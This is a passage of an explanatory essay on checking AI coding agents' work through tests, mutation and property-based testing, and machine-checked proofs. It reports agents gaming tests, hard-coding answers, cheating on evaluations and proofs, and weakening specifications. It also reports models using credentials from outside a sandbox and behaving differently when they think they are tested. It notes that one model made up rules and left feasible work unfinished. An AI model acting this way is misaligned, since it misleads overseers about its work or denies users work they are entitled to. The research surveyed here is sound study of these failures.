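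On the 145 clear problems, Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded answers to the tests in 0.7% of attempts, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) in 2.1% and Gemini CLI (running Gemini 2.5 Pro) in none. On the nine ambiguous problems, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%, or four, three and two problems. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but the difference is large for all three agents.

Averaged over the agents, about 1% of attempts at clear problems and 33% of attempts at ambiguous ones contain hard-coded answers. If a tenth of a team's tasks had tests as unfair as those for the ambiguous problems, about 4% of all attempts would contain hard-coded answers, and four-fifths of those would come from that tenth. Repairing unfair tests therefore also removes much of the incentive to game them.

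An agent can delete a test file without gaming the test. Gemini deleted the test script in six runs, but its solution was correct each time, and Gabor and colleagues think the model had learned to clean up after finishing a task. They count "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem, separately from gaming. These made up 21% of Claude Code's attempts on clear problems, so counting them as gaming would have made its gaming rate much higher.

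Gabor and colleagues compared more models on a common setup and found no clear trend in gaming over time across all developers. However, Anthropic's newer, more capable reasoning models gamed the tests less than its older ones. The benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so the newer models may still game tests on harder problems.

### Rates for the models of 2026

Anthropic also gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary based on Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed the tests 37.5% of the time, or 20% when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 54%, because the problems differ. Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic had not disclosed how it built or scored a similar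 set of problems for an earlier model.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, cover later models. They had language models examine 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. An attempt counted as a violation only with evidence that the agent knowingly used an improper method and that this affected its grade or was meant to. The results for SWE-Bench Pro changed sharply from one model to the next:

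| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of these violations involved finding the reference solution, not editing tests, so the table is weak evidence of how often current models tamper with tests. A task also counted if any of a model's passing attempts contained a violation. Some of the differences may arise because the runs didn't all have the same access to project history or the internet. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 5% for the Claude models, so it depends heavily on what agents can access in a benchmark.

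Even so, differences in which tasks the models passed probably don't explain the fall in violations from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had violations in 67%. The labels involve some judgment. Two of the researchers independently classified 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the language models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

Anthropic's newer models are also less likely to reach outside their sandbox, an enclosed environment for running code. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which had no solution inside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

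But Mythos 5.2 also internally treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who cites this finding in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits weren't coding tests, but they are a reason not to assume too readily that a low rate in an evaluation will hold in everyday work.

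### When cheating decides the score

Gaming can make a measurement of ability almost useless. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. The more than 100 tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and it detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

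If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. If they are left out, it is 71 hours, but with no data on several of the longer tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. None of the three rules resolves whether the model could have done those tasks honestly, because a cheating attempt doesn't show this. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust.

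METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. If future models show much less of it, METR may become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### How far do visible tests overstate quality?

All of these rates depend on someone deciding what counts as gaming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents' pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The agents build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each system, they get a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test may do both in the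 same query. The reference program passes both sets.

The *gap* is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The gap tends to grow with the size of the system. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. On this trend, the kernel's 90th percentile would be about 50 points above the parser's. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small systems had parts that were hard to combine, and some large ones divided neatly into modules.

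Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as reward hacking, but honest mistakes can also produce one. Suppose an agent writes a database in good faith, and each feature works in 95% of cases. It will pass about 95% of tests that use one feature but, if failures are independent, only 81% of tests that use four, a gap of 14 points.

Their evidence suggests that most of the gap arises this way. When they sorted the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. The database with the 65-point gap had separate code for each feature and no shared record of which columns existed, and they don't consider that deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which makes sense if the gap mainly reflects ability. On ImpossibleBench, by contrast, stronger models generally gamed the tests more.

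Showing agents tests of combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it increased the gap by 25 points, and on several others it made little difference. Sometimes the agents needed only this feedback, but at other times they apparently couldn't build a system whose parts worked together.

There was also at least one clear exploit, in which an agent produced a C "compiler" that had memorised the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the program choosing among its attempts discarded it because it scored lower on the visible tests.

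The gap therefore helps in deciding how much to trust a pass on the visible tests, but it is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. The remedy depends on the cause, because read-only tests can stop an agent from rewriting a check but can't make a badly designed database work.

### What does protection cost?

In *ImpossibleBench*, giving finished models stricter instructions made no statistically significant difference to their success on the original LiveCodeBench problems. During training, however, strict prohibitions made models more likely to sabotage work and lie, according to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's research. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for doing something forbidden also learns to disobey. Anthropic tried describing gaming as allowed during training instead.

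Hiding the tests lowers the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks, probably because agents can no longer see the names and formats that the tests require. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restores the lost performance, so Zhong and colleagues describe read-only tests as a middle ground. When a ticket changes the intended behaviour, however, a person has to update the old tests. Agents can still add their own tests in separate files, though even tests written in good faith may be weak.

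Letting agents stop and report reduces honest success relatively little, according to Zhong and colleagues, but someone has to deal with each report.

Restricting feedback has a clearer trade-off. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and gaming on those with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. If one task in ten had conflicting tests, feedback would add 2.7 passes on ordinary tasks and 0.5 gamed passes per 100 tasks. Feedback would then be worth allowing unless the harm from a gamed pass was more than about five times the benefit of an ordinary one.

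A model that games less may appear less capable. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, but Luo and colleagues found violations by Fable 5 on 12 of those 13. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had violations on 71 tasks. Most of the tasks on which Sol cheated therefore seem solvable without cheating, at least by Astra.

Too much caution could be a more serious problem. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions of medium and high complexity, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). An Anthropic spokesman said that users' complaints about unfinished tasks might have a similar cause, because Claude sometimes makes up rules during long sessions and follows them so strictly that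 it refuses actions it is allowed to take. There is no evidence that training against gaming caused this behavior. Further tests showed that changing the instructions and the surrounding software could reduce the early stops.

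## Can agents write the missing tests?

Most new work arrives without a test. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to implement the rule "orders over $50 ship free". The agent writes the function and then its tests:

```python
def shipping(total: float, discount: float) -> float:
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

assert shipping(60, 0) == 0
assert shipping(40, 0) == 5
assert shipping(60, 15) == 0
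```

The rule doesn't specify whether the $50 applies before or after a discount. The agent assumed before, but the shop meant after, so a customer who pays $45 for $60 worth of goods should also pay $5 for shipping. The last test's expected value comes from the same misreading as the code, even though the test covers the kind of order on which the two readings differ. All the tests therefore pass, and the last one will fail if someone later corrects the function.

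Someone who wrote tests from the rule alone might have expected 5 for that order. The function would then have failed the test, and somebody would have had to ask the shop what the rule meant.

### Tests written after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python exercises. For each model and task, the researchers kept the wrong solution whose fault was hardest to find. The model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. Tests written with the faulty code in the conversation detected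 about 14% of the faults, and tests written in a new conversation detected 25%.

Pasting the faulty code into a new conversation had a similarly bad effect on the tests. Adding the task description to the code improved results by only 1.9 percentage points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't solve the problem. On one collection, the models wrote better tests from deliberately vague descriptions alone than from the full description and the code.

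Wrong expected values probably explain the difference. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did, but detected it more. Many of the other tests therefore ran the faulty code but expected the wrong result, like the last shipping test. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected values directly, but they ruled out the number of tests as an explanation. Haiku wrote nearly twice as many tests when it checked its own work, but still detected fewer faults.

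Starting a new conversation is an easy way to improve the tests, but they still missed three-quarters of these faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models got more help, including inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit specification, and their tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. Both studies selected faults that are hard to find, so detection rates for ordinary mistakes should be higher.

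### Tests that reproduce a bug

A bug report makes the task easier because it gives the new test an objective requirement, which is to fail on the faulty code. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapted 1,983 SWE-bench tasks so that an agent reads the issue and writes tests that reproduce the bug instead of a fix. The best agent, running GPT-4, succeeded on 18.5% of a subset of 276 tasks.

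The researchers also had SWE-agent write both patches and tests, and kept only the patches that passed its tests. By the benchmark's own tests, 47.8% of the kept patches were correct, more than twice the share without the filter. But the filter kept only 20% of the correct patches. SWE-agent had fixed 50 of the 276 bugs, so these percentages imply that the filter kept about 10 correct patches and 11 wrong ones, and discarded about 40 correct ones.

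An agent that can fix a bug can't necessarily write a test for it. SWE-agent wrote a valid test for 44 tasks and a passing patch for 50, but it did both for only 7 tasks, about the 8 expected by chance. Different test writers also succeeded on different tasks. Four together covered 87 tasks, while the best one alone covered 51.

Test writers soon improved. *e-Otter++*, a system described in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), reproduced the bug on 63.0% of the 449 tasks in TDD-Bench Verified, which is a subset of SWE-bench Verified. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, ran its tests on patches by the same model. Claude's results came up earlier, and GPT-4o's were worse:

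| Model | Patches | Pass the generated tests | Of these, fail held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First version | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First version | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision helped Claude even less than the table suggests. After revision, 8 more patches passed both sets of tests, but one of them had already been correct, and revision broke two other correct patches. The net gain was 5 correct patches from 220 tasks.

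In one task, Django's admin pages displayed read-only JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes. The generated test checked only one simple value. The revised patch passed it by converting the value to JSON, but displayed the placeholder for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. The held-out test also checks that Django displays a value with no JSON form as it did before. The patch hides such values, which administrators could previously see, though the requirement is arguably unfair because the issue didn't mention them.

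When code and test disagreed, the model had to decide which to change. Claude brought them into agreement on 22 tasks, changing only the code in 18 and only the test in 3. Changing the code is sensible if the test is right, but more than a third of e-Otter++'s tests didn't reproduce the bug properly, and revising code to satisfy a wrong test makes the code wrong too. Hiding the test from the model and reporting only whether it passed didn't solve this problem. Code and test then came to agree on 14 tasks, and 8 of those patches were wrong.

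Both models are old by now, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

### Can current agents tell good patches from bad ones?

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder version of this exercise. They collected 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks, about 45 correct and 89 wrong per task. Each agent being tested wrote tests from the issue, and the researchers ran them on all of that task's patches.

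| Model | Tasks with the bug reproduced | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every patch sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

To count in the last column, tests must reproduce the bug and sort all 134 patches correctly. This is an extreme standard. Even tests with an independent 99% chance of judging each patch correctly would sort all 134 correctly on only 26% of tasks. Sol's lead over the two Claude models in that column isn't statistically significant.

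The middle columns are more useful because they give the error rates *a* and *b* from earlier. For Opus 5, *a* is about 14% and *b* about 33%, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 4.7. The invented check with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05 had almost the same factor, but it rejected only one correct patch in twenty, while these tests reject one in three. An agent that trusts its own tests will therefore often try to fix code that was already correct.

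Some of these errors may be errors in the benchmark. Lu and colleagues used the official tests to label patches, after removing tasks whose tests a language model had judged weak or too closely tied to one solution. In a task from the web server Caddy, a setting called `default_bind` caused a crash when it listed several addresses. Unlike the official tests, Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses and required an error for an empty setting, but the issue specified neither the order nor how to handle an empty setting. The tasks are also harder than average because Lu and colleagues dropped those on which every agent in a trial group could reproduce the bug.

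Training a model to write tests may also make it better at repairing code. When Lu and colleagues added examples of good test-writing to a small model's training data, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. The examples also made the training set much larger, which may explain part of the gain.

### What do an agent's own checks prove?

Agents also test their work as they go, even when they haven't been told to write a proper reproduction test. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, looked at what these checks prove. In one of their examples, an agent has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. It edits the code and then checks that the output is text, which would have passed before the edit too.

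Xu and Wu recorded every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit on 110 tasks, and reran each one on the original code and on the human-written reference patch. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original code. Such a check can show that the agent's patch hasn't broken something, but it isn't evidence that the bug is gone. Another 370 checks failed on both the original code and the reference patch, so they would reject a correct fix. The remaining checks, about 40%, detected the bug and accepted the reference patch.

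Most runs included at least one check that could detect the bug. But in 23.8% of runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch when the only checks it had seen pass were ones the faulty code would also have passed. On a subset of 20 tasks, the rate was 18.9% for Sol and 40.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model. Making Sol write a plan first and verify its work in a separate phase lowered its rate to 8.3%.

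Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent, after a passing check, whether the same check passed on the original code. This took a median of 11 seconds per run. The share of submissions without relevant evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent got only a general reminder to think about its evidence. But the share of bugs fixed barely changed, from 66.0% to 66.8%. The feedback may therefore mainly help reviewers, who can see whether any passing check was relevant to the bug.

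### Stand-ins for the real program

A test can also pass because it never runs the relevant code. Programmers often replace part of a program with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a fixed answer. This is useful when the real part would charge a credit card or depend on a slow web service. But suppose a function `invoice` subtracts the discount from the total and adds shipping, and an agent tests it like this:

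```python
with patch("checkout.shipping", return_value=5):
    assert invoice(60, 15) == 50
```

The test passes because the stand-in returns the right shipping charge. The real function returns 0, so the customer's invoice comes to $45.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They quote the programmer Kent Beck, who complained that a model had used a mock "even though the actual object is fine".

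The difference doesn't show that agents mock too much. Hora and Robbes searched for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and didn't judge whether each stand-in was necessary. Agents may also get more work that involves web services and databases. Still, mocks make a test easier to write and less likely to expose a fault between two parts of a program, so a reviewer should check what each one replaces. A quick check is to break the real `shipping` function on purpose, because if the invoice test still passes, it doesn't test that function.

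### Does coverage show that tests are good?

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. The three shipping tests reach 100% coverage, but one of them passes only if the program gives the wrong answer. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written in new conversations detected many more faults than tests written in old ones, although both sets executed 95–99% of the lines on average.

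Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, once from the faulty version of each method and once from the corrected one. Coverage was a useful indicator of which models' tests would catch a real bug when the tests were written from correct code, but it was unreliable when they were written from faulty code. A team can therefore use coverage to compare tests for a working program, but should be wary of using it to judge tests for code that an agent has just written.

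Low coverage is still a useful warning. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, Claude patches that passed the generated tests but failed the held-out tests had a median coverage of changed lines below 80%, compared with 100% for patches that passed both.

### Mutation testing

*SWE-ABS* used mutation testing to strengthen SWE-bench. This method plants small faults in the code to check whether any test fails. Changing `total > 50` to `total >= 50` in the shipping function leaves all three tests passing, because none of them covers an order of exactly $50. Adding a test for that order would catch the fault.

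Meta used this method in 2024 to protect its software against privacy faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that a language model read 10,795 classes (units of code), planted 4,660 faults and produced 571 new tests that catch such faults. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that looked only at coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), engineers were more likely to accept a test that was irrelevant to privacy if it improved coverage.

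Some planted changes don't affect what the program does. For example, `not total <= 50` means the same as `total > 50`, so no test can distinguish them, and people can waste time trying to write one. Meta's model identified such cases with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, which rose to 0.95 and 0.96 after simple preprocessing.

Mutation testing assumes that the existing code is right. If the planted change replaces `total` with `total - discount`, it fixes the function, and the last shipping test fails. The method would count that failure as a success for the test. More generally, the method needs tests that pass on the current code, which excludes any test that exposes an existing fault. A person therefore has to confirm the expected results and decide which kinds of fault are worth planting, as Meta did with privacy.

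### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, someone states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool tries to break it with hundreds of generated inputs. For the shop, the rule might be that shipping is free exactly when the customer pays more than $50 for the goods:

```python
assert (shipping(t, d) == 0) == (t - d > 50)
```

The tool would soon find an order that violates this. Many such tools then look for a simpler example, perhaps an order of $51 with a discount of $1. A person no longer has to think of the right input, but still has to supply the rule. If the agent that misread the request writes the rule, it will put `t` where `t - d` should be, and a million random orders will pass.

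Some rules apply to nearly every program, such as not crashing or misusing memory. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Opad, a tool that checks only for these two faults, rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as overfitted to their tests. But rejecting wrong patches doesn't create correct ones, so adding Opad to a repair program produced only one more correct repair.

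Someone also has to say which inputs are valid. If the tool tries a discount larger than the order, a strange result may not matter. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a crash can come from a generated test that uses the program incorrectly, and then the program doesn't need fixing.

### Differential testing

The shop could ask two agents to write the function separately and run both versions on the same thousand orders. If one version subtracts the discount before applying the rule and the other doesn't, their results will differ for an order of $60 with $15 off. The shop's owner then only has to answer "Does this customer pay for shipping?" and doesn't need to read either program. If both agents misread the rule in the same way, the results will match and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

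A test can also compare the new program with an older version. If the shop used to charge $5 for shipping on every order, the new function should give a different result only for orders that now ship free. A different charge on a $40 order would be a mistake, whichever reading of the rule is right.

How much this reveals depends on the inputs. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison of two tools on 381 Java patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. One tool exposed 274 by comparing them with the human fixes, and the other exposed 143. The first had more time to generate inputs (100 seconds rather than 60), but it also differed in other ways, so it's unclear why it exposed more.

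The human work lies in judging the differences, which can be hard, as the many undecided PatchDiff cases showed.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between several outputs of the same program, as in the earlier example of changing the sign of every number in a list. For the shop, one could require that an order reduced to $45 by a discount has the same shipping charge as an ordinary $45 order:

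```python
assert shipping(60, 15) == shipping(45, 0)
```

The agent's function returns 0 for one and 5 for the other, so the test fails. This kind of test is useful when the correct charge is hard to work out, for example because it depends on a carrier's complicated table of weights and distances.

As with the median, some true relations don't expose the fault. The agent's function would pass a test checking that a larger discount never makes shipping cheaper, because it ignores discounts.

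A person has to confirm that the relation should hold, which here means deciding whether the $50 applies before or after the discount. Agents can help by proposing relations in plain language, preferably before they write the function. The shop's owner can accept or reject "a discounted order ships for the same price as an ordinary order of that amount" without reading any code.

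## Can machine-checked proofs replace tests?

Once the shop's owner has approved a rule, such as free shipping exactly when the customer pays more than $50 for the goods, a tool can test the program against it on a million random orders. *Formal verification* means proving that the program obeys the rule for every possible order and having a machine check the proof. Unlike a type check, a proof can cover any property that someone can state in logic.

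### How does a proof work?

This function finds the largest number in a list of whole numbers:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The *precondition* is what must be true of the function's input, here that the list has at least one entry. The *postcondition* is what must then be true of the result, here that it is in the list and no entry is larger. Together they form the function's formal specification.

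A list can have any length, so nobody can trace the loop for every possible list. The proof instead uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is that `best` is the largest entry read so far.

Before the loop starts, the function has read only the first entry, and `best` equals it, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds and the function reads another entry, `x`. If `x` is larger than `best`, the function sets `best` to `x`, which is larger than everything before it. Otherwise `best` stays the same and is still at least as large as every entry read, including `x`. Either way the invariant still holds. The loop ends because the list is finite, and by then the function has read every entry, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

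In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, the programmer writes the conditions and invariants, and an automatic solver tries to prove that they hold. In Lean and Rocq, a person or an agent writes out the proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A reader doesn't have to trust the agent or read its proof, because a correct kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step.

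The reader does have to check the specification. Suppose someone specifies sorting by requiring each entry of the output to be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. If it didn't require the same number of times, a function could still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. A single test that sorts [2, 1, 2] and expects [1, 2, 2] would reject both wrong functions.

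### How SWE-Proof turns bug reports into proofs

The issues that coding agents work on don't come with formal specifications. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had agents write specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated a plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the bounds and each of the four sides to touch a point. The second requirement rules out bounds that are larger than necessary.

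The corrected code calls an existing function that can thin out the points. Verifying that function and everything it calls would quickly become unmanageable. The agent instead writes an assumption, called an *axiom*, that the function returns exactly the original points in order when thinning is switched off. The proof then shows that the new code meets the specification if the axiom is true. To test an axiom, the system runs the real function on random inputs and on cases that an agent chose, and sends the axiom back for revision if any result violates it. Ma and colleagues used three verification systems (Nagini, Velvet and Lean), and 150 of the 500 tasks needed an axiom in at least one of them.

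The agent that wrote each specification could see the reference patch and the hidden tests. The specification had to accept the reference patch and reject both the original faulty code and most versions of the patch with a small planted fault. Language models also tried to write wrong code that would satisfy the specification.

A proof can't establish three things that the guarantee depends on, and Ma and colleagues relied on tests for two of them. The first is that the formal specification matches what the person who filed the issue wanted, since the issue is in ordinary language. The second is that the axioms correctly describe the unchanged code, which Ma and colleagues tested but didn't verify. The third is that the verified code matches the code that runs, since the repository needs a Python patch and the proof is about a version written for the verification system. Ma and colleagues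 compared the two versions on at least 100,000 inputs, and a language model checked the correspondence step by step. They couldn't run the Velvet and Lean versions, so they tested Python translations of them, which they consider the weakest link.

The method also works only when a patch changes the values that some function computes. It failed in all three systems on 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, mostly because the reference patch only renamed or moved code.

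### What does a specification add?

Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verification systems.

| What the agent had besides the issue | Pass the hidden tests | Pass with a stricter check | The stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 58.2% | Search for differences from the reference patch |
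| A formal specification it wrote itself | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof against its own specification |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% | n/a | n/a |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof against the correct specification |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | Search for differences from the reference patch |

In the first row, a language model wrote tests that the reference patch passed but the agent's patch failed for 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of passing patches, but their 26.8% is a share of all 500 tasks.

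These counterexamples came from more testing, not from proofs. They also show only that a patch behaves differently from the reference. As with the differences that PatchDiff found, this doesn't always mean the patch is wrong.

A correct specification clearly helps, but the table doesn't show that it has to be formal. The agent did slightly better on the hidden tests with structured English than with a formal specification. The writer of the specifications had also seen those tests, so part of the gain may come from details that the specifications included and the issue left out. The same omissions make some tests unfair.

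Ma and colleagues argue that only formal specifications close the gap between passing tests and being correct, because the pass rate with structured English falls to 80.0% under the stricter check. But that check searched for differences from the reference. The patches with formal specifications were instead proved to meet them. A proof rules out every violation of the specification, while a search can miss a difference. However, a patch can meet its specification and still differ from the reference where the specification leaves the behaviour open. Separating these effects would require running the same search on the formally verified patches.

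The agent gained nothing from writing its own specification. In a separate experiment, it wrote specifications without also solving the issue, and a panel of language models accepted 56% of them. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little of the required behaviour. Suppose the shop has to correct its discount rule on both the checkout page and the invoice. An agent could write a correct specification for the checkout page alone, prove that its code meets that specification, and leave the discount wrong on the invoice.

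The quality of a specification is also a clue to the quality of the patch. Of the specifications the agent wrote while solving issues, the panel rejected 92.3% of those from unresolved tasks and 50.5% of those from resolved ones. Given the pass rate of 84.8%, this means about 97% of patches passed the hidden tests when the panel accepted the agent's specification, and about 75% when it didn't. Hard tasks may lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, but a reviewer can still use the specification as evidence about the patch.

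### How often can agents write verified code?

Success rates have risen quickly on small problems. In DafnyBench, a model gets a Dafny program with its specification and has to restore missing invariants and hints until the solver accepts it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate was about 68% in the original study. In a later study, the strongest single model reached 89%, and the models together solved about 96%. Writing both the code and the proof is harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 such problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Lean was the hardest, with a pass rate of 27% when the benchmark came out.

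Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vero* whether agents can write whole repositories and prove that the code meets its specifications. They translated 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes to write each program and prove that it met all its specifications. GPT-5.5 with its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8, partly because it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. No agent finished the ten hardest, even when it was given working code and only had to write the proofs.

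If even one specification is unproved, the code may still contain a bug that the proof would have ruled out. In 9 of the 16 projects that GPT-5.5 didn't finish, more than ten specifications remained unproved, typically in a cluster whose proofs needed the same few invariants.

Some agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. Their proofs were valid because the specifications didn't require efficiency. Agents also cheated on proofs, much as they do on tests. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed, the grader rejected its proof as cheating. An agent that can add its own axioms can prove anything, so the grader copies the agent's work into a fresh project and accepts only axioms on an approved list.

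### What have agents verified so far?

The largest example here is xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify its kernel, the part that manages memory, files and running programs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code. The work took 102 days, including building a new framework for such proofs.

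One of their theorems is that after a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world", apart from prompts and listed error messages. This holds however several processors interleave their work. But a kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, just as the empty list satisfied the faulty specification of sorting. A test can rule this out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can easily do so by running the system and looking at the screen.

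The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. For example, a request to stop process number 0 could mark an unused slot as stopped, so a later process in that slot would end as soon as it started. Several other bugs appeared only when two processors acted at almost the same moment, which makes them hard to catch with ordinary tests.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't read the proofs, but their prompts to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper. They also had to watch the specifications, because early in the project agents would change a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until it required nothing useful. Putting specifications and proofs in separate files helped. Near the end, they found that their theorem about surviving power cuts was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at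 every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it.

Other projects had narrower goals. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days on one function of a compression library. The proof rules out memory errors only in a transformed version of the code and only for inputs that meet the precondition. Tests supported this proof too, since running the real code against the formal model led to six corrections.

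*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, a language for critical systems. One encoder had a valid proof but worked for only one set of parameters, because its specification left out a necessary property.

### Will cheap proofs make verification ordinary?

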